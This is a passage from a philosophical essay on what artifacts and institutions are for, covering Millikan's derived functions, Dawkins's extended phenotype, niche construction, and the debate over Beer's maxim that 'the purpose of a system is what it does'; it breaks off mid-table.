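Copying can't explain what the first screwdriver was for. Millikan therefore adds that a new thing can get its function from the function of whatever produced it. She calls this a derived proper function. Roloff illustrates it with two of Millikan's animal examples.

A chameleon has a mechanism that changes its skin colour. For simplicity, this example treats the colour as camouflage, although it may also be for signalling to other chameleons. The mechanism is for producing whatever colour matches the background. If the chameleon sits on a leaf of a shade that no chameleon has sat on before, the mechanism has the function of producing that shade. The resulting colour has the function of hiding the animal, even though no ancestor had skin of that colour.

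Honeybees dance to direct other bees to nectar. The mechanism behind the dance is for matching the dance to the nectar's location, so that other bees go there and bring the nectar home. When the nectar is to the southeast, the dance is for sending bees southeast. The dance keeps this function even if something goes wrong and the bees arrive at a spot with no nectar.

Human toolmaking, on Millikan's account, works in a similar way:

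1. Our ancestors evolved a capacity to form intentions that suited their circumstances, and to act on them. This capacity isn't for producing any one intention, just as the chameleon's mechanism isn't for producing any one colour.
2. A joiner with a stiff screw forms the intention to make something that will turn it. Perhaps nobody has ever had this intention before. Its function is to bring about what it is about, namely a tool that turns screws.
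3. The intention guides her hands, so the function of her work at the forge is to produce such a tool.
4. The tool gets the function of turning screws from the intention behind it.

A Darwinian can therefore say that the first screwdriver was for screws, although there were no screws when the human capacity for planning evolved. Natural selection explains why people have intentions that can succeed or fail, and the content of each intention determines what the tool is for. The second step is the weak point because it depends on Millikan's theory of mind, in which an intention's function is to bring about its own content. Someone who rejects that theory can still say that the screwdriver is for screws because the joiner wanted it to be, but can't trace that purpose to evolution in this way.

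Once other people start copying the tool because it works, it gets a direct function as well. MacIntyre quotes Millikan's observation that the two kinds of function usually coincide. In the same passage, Millikan assigns a later user's purpose on a particular occasion to the user's behaviour, not to the tool. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* departs from her here by giving a screwdriver the further derived function of driving the particular screw someone now wants to drive.

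### Why the chain might not stop at the screw

Roloff's account of the bee raises the question of where derived functions end. The dance is for sending bees southeast and also for bringing in nectar, because the mechanism brings in nectar by sending bees to it. By the same reasoning, a screwdriver might be for turning screws and also for whatever the human capacity for planning was selected to achieve with tools, which could include shelter, food and perhaps, eventually, children.

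In the passage that MacIntyre quotes, Millikan mentions only the functions that a tool's designers intended. But nothing in the definition obviously rules out the longer chain. For the screwdriver this hardly matters, since turning screws and having a house are compatible. But the contraceptive pill's nearest function is to prevent pregnancy, which could conflict with a more distant function of helping people to leave descendants.

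Millikan does allow one thing to have conflicting functions when something has gone wrong in its production. Roloff's version of the definition requires that the producer made the item in roughly the way that explains how such producers have done their job in the past. That requirement is hard to apply to a capacity as flexible as human planning, so it is unclear whether anything has gone wrong when a chemist sets out to help people avoid having children. Either way, the pill would still be for preventing pregnancy, and the longer chain could at most add another function.

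Garson makes a different objection, that derived functions look ad hoc, because the theory denies functions to things that aren't copies and then adds a special rule to restore them. Roloff replies that matching the background is an ordinary selected function, and that producing this green on this leaf is just what that function requires here. This seems right, since it would be strange if selection could favour a mechanism because it matches colours without giving it the function of matching any particular colour.

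### New inventions and phantom functions

Even so, the theory now explains a new invention by appealing to its maker's intention, which some selectionists would like to avoid. Eaton tries to avoid this by denying that inventions are as new as they look. Edison's phonograph had precursors, including a machine a Frenchman had made about twenty years earlier. But that machine could record sound but not play it back, so its success can't explain why Edison's first phonograph was for playing sound back. Precursors explain many of an invention's parts, but they often don't explain the new thing it does.

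MacIntyre reports that Beth Preston takes the more radical position and accepts that prototypes have no proper functions. She thinks they still have functions, because she distinguishes two kinds. Things have proper functions because of their history, and causal-role functions, which she calls system functions, because of what they can do now. A plastic bottle that someone has just turned into a bird feeder has a system function. If manufacturers start making such bottles because people feed birds with them, that function can become a proper function.

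Preston argues that Millikan applies the notion of derived function too broadly. Glasses correct people's vision by resting on their noses, so Preston thinks Millikan's reasoning would also give noses the function of holding up glasses. Millikan answers that Preston has misread her, and that a thing doesn't get a proper function just because something else makes use of it. An artifact gets its derived functions from the people who made it, and noses don't get any from opticians because opticians don't make them.

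Preston's two kinds of function don't cover every case, as Vermaas and Houkes pointed out in an exchange with her in 2003. Some artifacts seem to be for things that no artifact of their kind has ever been able to do. Preston calls these phantom functions. Amulets, for example, are supposed to protect against the evil eye. Protection can't be their selected effect, because they have never provided any, and it can't be their system function, because they can't provide it now.

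According to Artiga, Preston conceded in her reply that phantom functions are intuitively plausible. But she thinks no theory can satisfy every reasonable demand, and she would give up the demand to account for phantom functions. The position is defensible, but it implies that people who buy amulets are wrong about what amulets are for, as well as about whether they work.

A selectionist can partly answer this by finding something that amulets really do. Perhaps they reassure people, and people keep making them for that reason, which would make reassurance a real selected effect. But an amulet's reassurance depends on the wearer thinking that it is for something else, so reassurance can hardly be all that the amulet is for. Bug zappers raise a similar problem. Preston suggests that they may kill too few mosquitoes to make much difference, and some evidence indicates that they even increase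 the number nearby. If people keep buying them because the crackling sounds effective, then a strict selection theory implies that the purpose of a bug zapper is to crackle.

Millikan's derived functions avoid this result, because somebody made the first zapper to get rid of mosquitoes. Preston objects to theories that rely on intentions. She argues that people may keep reproducing a useless object out of tradition or deference to authority, without anyone believing that it works, so no present maker need have the relevant intention. Artiga points out that this is a problem only for theories that also require the intention to explain why people reproduce the object.

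### Longy's single definition

Several philosophers have tried to combine selection and intention more neatly. Longy (2007), in *Artifacts and Organisms*, argues that neither alone can account for every artifact function. Longy also thinks that simply adding them together doesn't work, and that a theory with one rule for some artifacts and another for the rest mixes two very different sorts of property. Letting the maker's thoughts decide an artifact's function is, for Longy, too subjective. Suppose Boris puts a part into a machine, and the part both cools the liquid running through it and reflects light. If his thoughts decide its function, the part is for cooling if he was thinking about cooling and for reflecting if he was thinking about light, even if nothing else differs.

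Her alternative is a single definition based on probability. Things of a certain type have the function of doing F if they have an objective property that gives them a definite probability of being able to do F, and they are there because of that property. For hearts, the property is roughly belonging to a species in which selection favoured earlier hearts for pumping. For a new kind of hair dryer, it is being built to a specification that, given the laws of physics, will probably produce a dryer that blows warm air.

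Longy argues that probability applies to a hair dryer, even though any particular dryer either works or doesn't, because the dryer is also a member of a type, and the proportion of duds in the type depends on real features of how people make and sell it. A factory that aims to keep duds below 0.5% might choose between expensive parts and cheap ones screened by a device that removes 98% of the faulty ones. If 100 out of 1,000 cheap parts are faulty, the device removes 98 of them and leaves 2 faulty parts among 902, or about 0.2%. The cheap parts are then good enough, provided that one bad part makes one bad dryer and nothing else goes wrong. Competition and the cost of failures help to set the target, so the final proportion of duds reflects the market and not just an observer's ignorance.

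This definition covers new inventions, and it prevents anyone from giving a tea bag the function of flying to the moon. But it doesn't entirely resolve the case of Boris. His part has a good chance of cooling and a good chance of reflecting. Both facts are objective, but which of them is the reason the part is there still depends on what Boris wanted. Longy allows a maker's intention to be the process by which a property brings an artifact into existence, so her theory restricts the role of intentions without removing it. Amulets presumably fail her test too, because they have no chance of warding off the evil eye.

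### Artiga's two aspects

Artiga treats selection history and intention as two dimensions of a single property, function. In a paradigm case, people have reproduced things of a certain type partly because those things did F, and someone with control over the object designs, makes or uses it to do F. Either condition alone is probably enough for a function, though a marginal one. Hammers satisfy both conditions, and a rock that happens to block the wind satisfies neither. Amulets satisfy only the intention condition, while totem poles that strengthen a tribe's identity without anyone noticing satisfy only the reproduction condition.

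The requirement of control excludes idle thoughts. Deciding in your living room that the Eiffel Tower is a giant bird's nest doesn't make it one. But little control is needed. Artiga thinks that if you deliberately leave a plant growing in your garden because your neighbour is allergic to it, the plant has the function of annoying your neighbour.

He has a reasonable explanation of why amulets are marginal. You can predict a good deal about something's shape and material if you know it is for keeping off rain, but almost nothing if you know only that it is for keeping off the evil eye. Totem poles are marginal because the people who use them may not know what they are for, whereas we usually expect users to know.

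Artiga insists that he is describing one kind of function, just as penguins and robins are both birds although penguins are less typical. Since either condition is enough, his account could also be read as two theories joined by an "or". A more practical problem arises when the conditions conflict. Edison intended his phonograph for dictation, but people soon wanted more phonographs because they played music. Artiga's theory gives those early machines two functions, each atypical in some way, and has no rule for choosing between them.

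That may be the right answer for a machine whose purpose was changing. But on Artiga's theory the pill is as clear a case as the hammer, because its design goal is also the reason companies keep making it.

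## The view that artifacts serve their builders' genes

On a selection theory, a beaver's dam gets its purpose from the success of the builder's genes, while a screwdriver gets its purpose from the success of earlier screwdrivers. Some evolutionary researchers think the explanation of the dam also applies to human artifacts, so that a house, a lipstick or a cathedral is ultimately for spreading its makers' genes.

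### Webs, nests and dams

This view is very plausible for animals. In *Seven Reasons (Not) to Neglect Niche Construction*, Laland and Sterelny (2006) count about 9,500 known species of ants and 2,000 of termites, almost all of which build nests, and at least 34,000 species of spiders, almost all of which spin silk shelters or egg sacs. Few of these animals can have much idea of what they are building. Yet termite mounds keep temperature and humidity steady and shut out all but the most specialised predators, which would be hard to explain without natural selection.

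*A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* explains that natural selection can improve nests, provided the ability to build them is heritable. *The significance of building behavior in the evolution of animal architecture* describes behaviour as the link between genes and nests, since how a bird piles up twigs or weaves grass determines the size, shape and strength of its nest.

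The biologist Richard Dawkins argued in his 1982 book *The Extended Phenotype* that this extra link makes no important difference. An organism's phenotype consists of the traits that its genes help to produce, such as fur colour. But a gene directly controls only the making of proteins, and fur colour is already several steps removed from that. Dawkins saw no good reason to limit the phenotype to the organism's body. If a gene's effects on behaviour lead to a dam, and the dam affects how well the gene spreads, the dam is as much part of the phenotype as fur colour is.

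Dawkins also applied this idea to parasites. Hairworms need to reach water to reproduce, and they cause infected crickets to drown themselves. On his account, the drowning is part of the worm's extended phenotype, even though the cricket does it. So an animal's behaviour can benefit another animal's genes instead of its own.

### Dawkins's condition

In Dawkins's view, not everything a gene leads to is for the gene's benefit. *The gene's-eye view of culture* (Baumard, André and colleagues, 2023) quotes the condition he set for dams in his 2004 reply to papers about his idea by Laland, Turner and Jablonka. Genetic differences must cause differences in dams in such a way that, over generations, the genes associated with good dams survive at the expense of rivals associated with bad ones. A dam also recharges the groundwater, but this is a side effect unless it helps the genes behind the dam.

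A small calculation shows what the condition requires. Suppose half the beavers in a valley carry an allele, or gene variant, that makes them build better dams. These beavers each leave three surviving offspring, while the others each leave two. For simplicity, assume each offspring has one parent and inherits its allele.

- Mean fitness is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.5.
- The allele's share of the next generation is (0.5 × 3) / 2.5 = 0.6.

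If nothing else changes, mean fitness is then 2.6 and the allele's share rises again, to 1.8 / 2.6, or about 0.69. Better dams become common because the beavers that build them leave more young than their neighbours.

Suppose every family in a town has two surviving children until a clinic opens, and three afterwards. Half the townspeople carry an allele that makes them keener to found clinics. Mean fitness rises from 2 to 3, a larger increase than any in the beaver example, but the allele's share of the next generation is (0.5 × 3) / 3 = 0.5, the same as before. There is no selection for clinics, because people without the allele gain as much as people with it.

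Both results follow from one rule:

Δp = Cov(g, w) / w̄

Here Δp is the change in the allele's share of the population, g is 1 for carriers and 0 for non-carriers, w is an individual's number of surviving offspring, and w̄ is the mean of w. The covariance is the average of g × w minus the product of the averages of g and w. For the beavers this is 1.5 − (0.5 × 2.5) = 0.25, and dividing by 2.5 gives the rise of 0.1. For the town it is 1.5 − (0.5 × 3) = 0. The formula is the simplest case of the Price equation. Scott-Phillips, Laland and colleagues (2014) likewise write in *The Niche Construction Perspective* that natural selection results when genetic variation goes along with variation in fitness.

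Covariance isn't enough, though, because it can arise by luck. Imagine two towns of equal size, one with 60% carriers of some allele and the other with 40%. A charity tosses a coin and builds its clinic in the first town. Families there now have three children, while families in the other town have two. The allele's overall share rises from 0.5 to (0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2) / 5 = 0.52. But the allele had nothing to do with the clinic, so nobody should conclude that the clinic is for spreading it. This is why Dawkins requires a causal link from the gene to the artifact as well as an effect on the gene's success.

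Who gets the benefit also matters. *The factors that favor adaptive habitat construction versus non‐adaptive environmental conditioning* reports a simulation in which many genes influenced how much individuals improved their habitat. Selection favoured construction more when the benefits were more likely to go to the builder or its close relatives, which agrees with earlier models. Woodrats' middens and mole rats' burrows fit this pattern. A clinic that one clan founded and kept for its own children would be much more like a dam than a clinic open to the whole town would be.

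Dawkins argues that an architect's buildings are not part of his extended phenotype, because the design of his latest building makes his particular alleles neither more nor less likely to spread. This is an empirical claim, and there could be exceptions. Perhaps good architects earn more and raise larger families, and perhaps some of their talent is heritable. But in that case the money makes the difference, and it would have the same effect if the architect had earned it in another profession.

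Dawkins doesn't draw the line between people and other animals, either. *The Extended Phenotypics Institute* describes an imaginary research centre that opens in 2032, with a museum that displays nests, hunting nets and bowers beside their human equivalents. The surrounding laboratories study the genetics of animal artifacts. But the centre's fieldwork on toolmaking and tool use by chimpanzees, sea otters and woodpecker finches belongs to memetics, which treats ideas and habits as things that spread by copying. A chimpanzee's tool, like a screwdriver, may therefore be a product of copied ideas and habits rather than of its maker's genes.

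### Niche construction

Laland and the philosopher Kim Sterelny accept that selection favoured genes for dam-building, but they think this explanation is incomplete. They advocate niche construction theory, which concerns how organisms change their own or others' environments and how these changes affect selection. A dam alters the plants along the bank, the flow of the river and the cycling of nutrients, so it changes which *other* beaver traits are advantageous. Beaver families can maintain a dam for decades, so young beavers inherit a pond from their ancestors as well as genes. Laland and Sterelny call the pond an ecological inheritance.

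Suppose earthworms enrich the soil over many generations, and the richer soil favours worms with a different kind of skin. Models of this kind of feedback suggest that if selection for soil-working stops, the soil may keep improving for a while, and the worms' skin will keep evolving in the same direction. Laland and Sterelny call this evolutionary momentum.

Dawkins treats the dam as an effect of the beaver's genes, much like its teeth, while niche construction theorists treat it as part of the environment that selects among beavers. Niche construction makes it easier to describe the dam's effects on genes that have nothing to do with building. If the extended phenotype of a dam-building gene includes all the gene's effects outside the body, it seems to include these too, which is awkward for a theory about how a gene promotes its own success. But Dawkins can use his condition to reply that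 an effect on genes for, say, swimming is a real consequence of the dam but doesn't help to explain why there are dams unless it also affects the success of the genes for building them.

Dawkins was not won over, and Scott-Phillips and colleagues quote his 2004 verdict that niche construction "is a phrase that should be abandoned forthwith". Their paper is a collaboration between Laland and four sceptics, who object that the term covers any change an organism makes to the world, including the warm air around a mammal and the chemicals its corpse releases into the soil. Such changes can raise or lower fitness, so the sceptics don't think niche construction can explain why organisms fit their environments so well. Laland replies that most of what organisms do to their surroundings must help them in the short run, or they wouldn't stay alive.

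Wolff, Wierucka and colleagues (2021), in *Building behavior does not drive rates of phenotypic evolution in spiders*, compared spiders that build with spiders that don't, and found that the use of artifacts explained little of the variation in how fast their bodies evolved. This counts against the view that building generally determines how fast animals evolve, but webs may still have changed selection on particular traits.

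Dairy farming is the best human example of niche construction. All babies can digest lactose, the sugar in milk, but only some adults can, and the alleles that let them are more common in populations with a history of dairying. It now appears that farming came first and made these alleles useful, though many biologists once thought that the alleles spread first. In terms of the rule above, dairying created a covariance between lactose tolerance and fitness where there had been little or none. Yet Laland points out that no genes for dairy farming outcompeted genes for not farming. Milk pails helped to change human genes, but it doesn't follow that anyone's genes explain milk pails, and it would be very odd to say that milk pails are *for* spreading lactose tolerance.

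An artifact can have a large effect on evolution without being an adaptation. Advocates of niche construction say something similar about human housing, which improves the fit between people and their surroundings but isn't strictly an adaptation. This distinction helps to describe what artifacts do, but it weakens any argument that infers an artifact's purpose from its genetic effects.

### From the capacity to the product

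Baumard and colleagues think that Dawkins gave up on human artifacts too easily. They argue that his condition suits animals with fixed routines but not flexible animals. Male bowerbirds build elaborate bowers to attract females and decorate them with up to several thousand objects. Where people live nearby, these can include plastic chips, coins, nails and rifle shells. Apes build a nest almost every day, and have used cotton sheets and shredded newspaper. A bower decorated with rifle shells is still a sexual display, even though no gene for using them ever displaced a rival gene. Selection favoured an ability to use whatever would attract females.

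Baumard and colleagues say the same about people. We have evolved goals, such as food, status and partners, and general abilities, such as memory and planning, that help us find new ways to achieve them. Someone who breaks a bone with a stone, puts on make-up or invents writing is then doing much the same thing as the bowerbird with the shell. People can invent writing without a gene for it if they already want to communicate and keep track of their resources, and can see that marks on a surface would help. On this account, writing, religious rituals and constitutions are all extended phenotypes.

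Baumard and colleagues also apply this view to artifacts with many makers. When two birds build a nest together, its design is a compromise between interests that partly conflict, and biologists can treat it as the joint phenotype of both. Baumard and colleagues treat the cathedral of Notre-Dame in Paris as a joint phenotype of the clergy, the king, the guilds and the population that helped to pay for it. This is quite a promising way to think about why cathedrals look as they do, but it makes Dawkins's condition very hard to apply. We can ask whether birds with certain alleles build better nests and raise more chicks, but it isn't clear which alleles to compare for a cathedral, or what a better cathedral would have done for them. The clergy, who presumably wanted the grandest building, weren't supposed to have children, although benefits to relatives such as nephews would also count towards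 their fitness.

Selection very probably favoured capacities that toolmaking relies on, such as planning, memory and the ability to learn techniques. Early humans who had these capacities must often have eaten better, and presumably some of their children survived as a result. Some researchers have suggested that early stone tools were partly under genetic control. If so, those tools may have met Dawkins's condition in the same way as dams do. But the capacities behind toolmaking are also useful for finding water, keeping friends and winning arguments, so selection may never have favoured toolmaking in particular.

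Sterelny and Griffiths (1999), in *Sex and Death*, call a trait an *adaptation* only if it exists because selection favoured it for one or more of its effects, however useful it may be now. By that standard, computer use is not an adaptation, since the reason it spread was not that computer users had more children. It almost certainly depends on general capacities that haven't changed in the few thousand years since people began to read. Those capacities may well be adaptations, but that doesn't make everything people do with them an adaptation.

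Baumard and colleagues' argument requires the purpose of the capacity to carry over to its products. Suppose an allele makes people more inventive, so that each carrier makes ten new things in a lifetime. One is a fishing net, which adds two surviving children. Eight make no difference. One is a bad raft, which reduces the number of surviving children by one, on average. If people without the allele have two surviving children, carriers have 2 + 2 − 1 = 3, and an allele that starts at 0.5 rises to 0.6, just as the beavers' did. The allele spreads despite the raft because its spread depends only on the total. We therefore can't infer that selection favoured any particular invention from the fact that it favoured inventiveness.

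This doesn't settle the matter, because a thing can have a function that it fails to perform. The immune system makes new antibodies in response to new pathogens. A new antibody that turns out to be useless still seems to be for fighting infection, because selection favoured the system for doing that. The raft could likewise be for reproduction, but bad at it.

I think the answer is that all antibodies have roughly the same job, and so do all bowers, but human tools don't.

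Every tool is meant to do something its maker wanted, as a net is meant to catch fish and a flute to play tunes. That purpose is the tool's design goal, or what Millikan would call its derived proper function. The claim that tools are for their makers' reproduction needs a further premise, that whatever people want is itself for reproduction.

The pill is a hard test for that premise. Baumard and colleagues could say that it serves evolved desires, perhaps for sex, comfort or status, and they may be right. But selection presumably favoured those desires because satisfying them usually led to more surviving descendants, and the pill lets people satisfy them without having children. The same human capacities produced the pill and the ovulation test, so the inference from capacity to product would imply that both are for reproduction. Because it gives the same answer for a product that prevents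 births and one that promotes them, we can learn something from it about the people who made these products, but very little about what either product is for.

Baumard and colleagues are right that an artifact can serve its builder's genes without a gene for that exact design. The bower with rifle shells meets Dawkins's condition if heritable differences in how well males use the available materials affect how many females they attract. A human house could meet it too, in a society where families build their own homes, the skill is partly heritable, and better homes keep more children alive. But most people in rich countries live in houses that somebody else built, so a warm bedroom helps their children equally, however well the parents can build.

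"It helps the builder's genes" is therefore a good answer to what a dam is for, even if the beaver only wanted to stop the noise of running water. To say the same of a screwdriver, we would have to show that heritable differences in the screwdrivers people made affected how well the genes behind those differences spread, and it is hard to see how they could have.

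## The view that a system's purpose is what it does

The views so far trace an artifact's purpose to something that came before it, such as its maker's plan or the success of earlier copies. The British management consultant Stafford Beer looked at results instead. His maxim, "the purpose of a system is what it does", often shortened to POSIWID, comes from his 1979 book *The Heart of Enterprise*. People apply it mostly to institutions, such as hospitals, police forces and government departments. An institution's purpose is harder to identify than a screwdriver's because institutions have many makers, who often disagree, and do many things at once.

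### What Beer wanted from the maxim

In *What is cybernetics?*, a 2001 address, Beer (2002) called the maxim a bald fact and a better starting point than anyone's supposed good intentions. Suppose a company says that safety comes first, but its workers keep having accidents and it changes nothing. When they complain, the managers point to the safety policy. The workers can use the maxim to reject that reply. According to Quality Digest, there is no point in claiming that a system's purpose is to do what it consistently fails to do.

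Beer's examples were partly jokes. He lived in west Wales, forty miles from a mainline station, and had to get there on a noisy train with no smoking carriage. He concluded that the purpose of the train was to stop him from working or smoking. A car company took so long to move spare parts between garages that other things went wrong with his car before the first part arrived. The company may have seen this as a way to keep little money tied up in parts, but Beer saw a system for not supplying them. He accepted that such conclusions might be absurd. He held that the observer imputes the purpose, and Quality Digest quotes his advice that a good observer imputes it from the system's actions.

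That is a rule for observers, and two observers who follow it can attribute different purposes to the same spare-parts department. The popular version is stronger. In *Systems*, Dash (2024) recommends starting from the assumption that somebody designed a system to produce exactly the results it does, so the machine is never broken. This can be a useful starting point for examining an institution, but as a theory of purpose it implies that nothing can malfunction, and that a smoke alarm with a flat battery has the purpose of staying silent.

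### Causal roles and side effects

The philosopher Robert Cummins developed a more careful theory that also leaves out intentions and history. In *Functional Analysis* (1975), he holds that a part's function is whatever it can do that helps explain what the system containing it can do.

A city's bus system can get half a million people to work. We explain how by breaking this ability down into simpler things the parts can do. The drivers steer, the depots keep the buses running, and the timetable spaces them out. Spacing out the buses is therefore a function of the timetable. The exhaust fumes don't help anyone get to work, so they have no function in this analysis.

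This separates purposes from side effects only because we began by asking how people get to work. Buses also spread flu. An epidemiologist explaining how an outbreak crossed the city might find that the interchange stations mix passengers from different districts and that the timetable packs them together at rush hour. In her analysis, the interchanges have an important function in spreading flu, though nobody would say that they are *for* spreading it. Cummins thinks an analysis is more worthwhile when it explains something complicated by much simpler abilities, but the spread of flu through a bus network is complicated enough to meet that standard.

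*Functional Analysis and Etiology* agrees with Cummins that this kind of analysis mainly aims to explain what a system can do now, not why its parts are there, but argues that he goes too far in making history irrelevant to function. If that is the aim, we shouldn't expect the analysis to identify which of a part's many effects the part is there for. Beer's maxim is even less selective, because Cummins counts an effect as a function only if it contributes to some ability we have chosen to explain.

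Both approaches give odd results for reproduction. The contraceptive pill usually reduces the number of descendants its users leave, so the maxim, taken literally, makes this reduction as much a part of the pill's purpose as preventing pregnancy. None of the views in the earlier sections implies that. On a causal-role theory, the effect on descendants counts as a function if we want to explain how a country keeps its population steady, but not how a couple finishes two degrees before having children.

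### The argument of 2025

In 2025 the psychiatrist Scott Alexander attacked the maxim on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. If it were true, he argued, the purpose of a cancer hospital would be to cure two-thirds of its patients, and the purpose of the New York bus system would be to emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide. He thinks both claims are obviously false, because the hospital tries to cure as many people as it can but cancer is hard to cure, and the buses' emissions are a side effect of moving people. He adds that the maxim implies that a defeated army's purpose was to lose.

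Many readers replied that nobody means the maxim so literally. Alexander's best answer, in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, is to ask which purpose helps us predict what the hospital does. Suppose its cure rate is about to rise to 70%, and somebody proposes to lower it back to 66% by getting one of the doctors to start drinking again. The hospital would fire that person, but it would eventually adopt a cheap and easy change that cured more patients. The purpose "cure as many patients as possible" predicts both reactions, neither of which follows from "cure 66% of patients".

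He makes the same point about Iran's intelligence service, which keeps failing to stop Israel from infiltrating the country's nuclear programme. Someone who assumes that the service is trying to stop this will expect it to question security staff and intercept Israeli messages. Rejecting that assumption because of the failures leaves no reason to expect these activities rather than an unrelated one such as gardening. This is a good argument against the negative half of the maxim, because it shows that a purpose can explain what an institution keeps attempting even if it hardly ever succeeds.

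The most popular defence of the maxim among Alexander's readers was that if a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, we should consider whether it is succeeding at a hidden one. Alexander agrees that we should consider this, but objects that the maxim makes a hidden purpose sound like the only possible explanation. One reader suggested that organisations in San Francisco take money to solve homelessness and benefit when it continues. Alexander answers that some of these groups build shelters while others try to stop the police from forcing people into them. Each group does roughly what it claims, and their efforts partly cancel out. If we treat them all as one system whose purpose is to preserve homelessness, we are less likely to notice this conflict.

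Aashish Reddy made the best case for the other side in his reply, *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes What It Does*. He accepts that cancer is hard to cure and that the Ukrainian army faces a powerful enemy, but he thinks other bad outcomes result from how an institution rewards and penalises its own people. His example is the Civil Service. Its members may see themselves as driving rapid change, but he thinks it would be absurd to call this the institution's purpose when it gives them incentives to be slow and cautious. The institution could change those incentives, whereas no hospital can decide to make cancer easier to treat.

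Alexander replies that "purpose" and "goal" are synonyms, so we can say that the Civil Service has the goal of delivering change but that perverse incentives prevent it from doing so. For Reddy, however, goals are states of individual minds, and an institution doesn't have a mind. Its founders may have wanted one thing and its present leaders another, while many of its staff mainly want promotion. An average of these goals might be something nobody wants.

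Another of Alexander's readers, Leah Libresco Sargeant, suggested a test that helps with both examples, which is to ask whether the system would switch if it could have the good effect without the bad one. The cancer hospital would, and New York's bus operator would presumably accept free electric buses. If the Civil Service turned down a quicker procedure that was just as cheap and safe, we would have some reason to think that slowness was more than a side effect. The test depends on what a system would do if circumstances changed, as well as on what it actually does. Alexander's argument about the hospital and Reddy's about incentives do too, so by this point neither of them is defending Beer's maxim as it stands.

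Alexander has a fair worry about the test. Suppose a charity could help the poor just as much without paying its chief executive anything. The board, the donors and most of the staff would agree to that, but the chief executive wouldn't. The charity's behaviour is a compromise between these people, so the question of whether the system would switch may have no clear answer.

Reddy also connects an institution's purpose with whatever justifies its continued existence, such as a problem it solves. But an institution can solve a problem without existing for that reason.

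### When a benefit explains an institution

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* gives the example of a sociologist who says that the purpose of monogamy is to preserve the family structure. She might mean only that monogamy has this effect, or she might mean that societies have monogamy because it has this effect, which is a claim that needs much more evidence.

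In 1949 Robert Merton distinguished manifest functions, which are useful consequences that the people involved intend and recognise, from latent functions, which are unnoticed benefits such as those totem poles may have. His best-known example is the rain ceremonies of the Hopi, a Native American people. The manifest function of a ceremony is to bring rain, which it presumably doesn't do. Its latent function is to strengthen the group by bringing scattered members together. Some effects, such as the fumes from buses, fit neither category, because everybody knows about them but nobody wants them, and they are hardly useful.

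Merton's distinction makes it easier to notice hidden benefits, but a hidden benefit may have nothing to do with why an institution survives. The philosopher Jon Elster set out what a full explanation would need in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). On his account, an institution's effect on a group explains the institution only if five things are true:

1. The institution produces the effect.
2. The effect is good for the group.
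3. The people who keep the institution going don't intend the effect.
4. The group doesn't recognise the effect, or at least doesn't realise that the institution causes it.
5. The effect helps to maintain the institution, through a feedback loop that passes through the group.

Elster's main complaint was that sociologists often showed that an institution had benefits and then took the feedback loop for granted.

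Suppose some families who live far apart meet every summer for a rain ceremony, and the meeting keeps them on good terms. This benefits them because they help one another in hard winters. They come to bring rain, and it has never occurred to them that the ceremony keeps them on good terms. The first four conditions therefore hold.

The feedback loop is harder to establish. Perhaps families who are on good terms enjoy seeing each other and come back the next summer, while families who have quarrelled stay at home. In that case, the good relations help to keep the ceremony going. But perhaps families come back because it usually rains within a few weeks and they credit the ceremony. The good relations would then be a by-product, and the ceremony would survive even if it left families on bad terms.

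We could learn something from cases where one of these factors changes without the other. If the families dig a reliable well and stop caring about rain, but still meet every summer, this suggests that good relations are keeping the ceremony going. If a new weekly market brings them together all year round and attendance at the ceremony doesn't fall, this suggests that the belief about rain does more to sustain it. Both could matter.

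The same questions apply to Reddy's example. Perhaps officials miss their next promotion if they back a bold scheme that fails, so cautious people reach the top and then promote others like themselves. Caution would persist because it helps officials' careers, whether or not it helps the public. If senior officials understand this and protect the rules on purpose, then Elster's third and fourth conditions fail, and the explanation is the ordinary one that people with power are keeping an arrangement that suits them. Investigators would test the first explanation with evidence such as promotion records, and the second with evidence such as memos.

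### Markets and cooperation

The economist Armen Alchian described a particularly clear feedback loop in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He imagined thousands of motorists leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where cars will still be running later, without knowing anything about the drivers' reasons. Similarly, firms that make a profit tend to survive and attract imitators, and firms that keep losing money disappear, whether their managers were clever, confused or merely lucky.

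Profit can therefore explain why a firm still exists even if nobody in it cares much about profit. Suppose a bookshop owner wants to get people reading poetry. Poetry hardly sells, but greetings cards do, and the three other bookshops in town, which didn't stock cards, have closed. Her shop has survived because it sells cards. It would be strange to tell her that she is wrong about what her shop is for, though a historian of the town's shops would learn more from her accounts than from what she hoped to achieve.

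Alchian's argument depends on competition. A police force doesn't usually go out of business because another force solves more crimes, and an army may face a serious test only once in fifty years. Most of the institutions that Alexander and his critics discuss are somewhat protected from competition, so it is risky to assume that whatever they do is what keeps them going. A government might keep paying for a useless department because closing it would be embarrassing.

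Frank Hindriks and Francesco Guala (2021), in *The functions of institutions*, argue that institutions in general exist and persist because of the benefits of cooperation. On their account, promoting cooperation is the function that institutions have because of their history, and a particular institution, such as money or traffic rules, has the function of solving one or more cooperation problems. For example, each driver keeps left because the others do, this prevents crashes, and so the rule survives. Drivers know this, so Elster's requirement that people be ignorant of the benefit isn't met. That requirement makes sense for latent functions, but a benefit can also maintain an institution when the people who enjoy it know about it.

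Hindriks and Guala distinguish this historical function from a second one, securing values through norms. People can appeal to values such as safety or fairness when they want to redesign an institution. But Hindriks and Guala don't think those values belong in the definition of an institution, since a bad institution is still an institution.

This view works less well when the benefits are very unequal. Serfdom required a kind of cooperation, and it may have been better for some serfs than having no protection. But it surely lasted in large part because it benefited landowners who could punish anyone who left. The feedback loop passed through the landowners, so asking only what serfdom did for "society" could miss the main cause of its survival.

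### What people count as an institution's purpose

Alexander and Reddy disagree partly about how people use the word "purpose", which psychologists have tested. Prinzing, Rose and colleagues (2025), in *From Artifacts to Human Lives*, ran three online studies with 3,430 participants in total. The studies used short stories about six kinds of thing: artifacts, institutions, animals, body parts, sacred objects and human lives. After each story, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with a statement about the thing's purpose.

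One of the institutions was the Jolly Candy company, which Joel and Tamara founded in 1967. In some versions they founded it specifically to sell lollipops called rocket pops, and in others to sell different things. Later they decided either to sell only rocket pops or to stop selling them. Participants then rated the statement that the company's purpose is to sell rocket pops.

Both the original design and the present use made a clear difference in all six domains, but their relative importance varied. These are the estimated increases in agreement, in points on the seven-point scale:

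| Domain | Original design | Present use |
|---|---|---|
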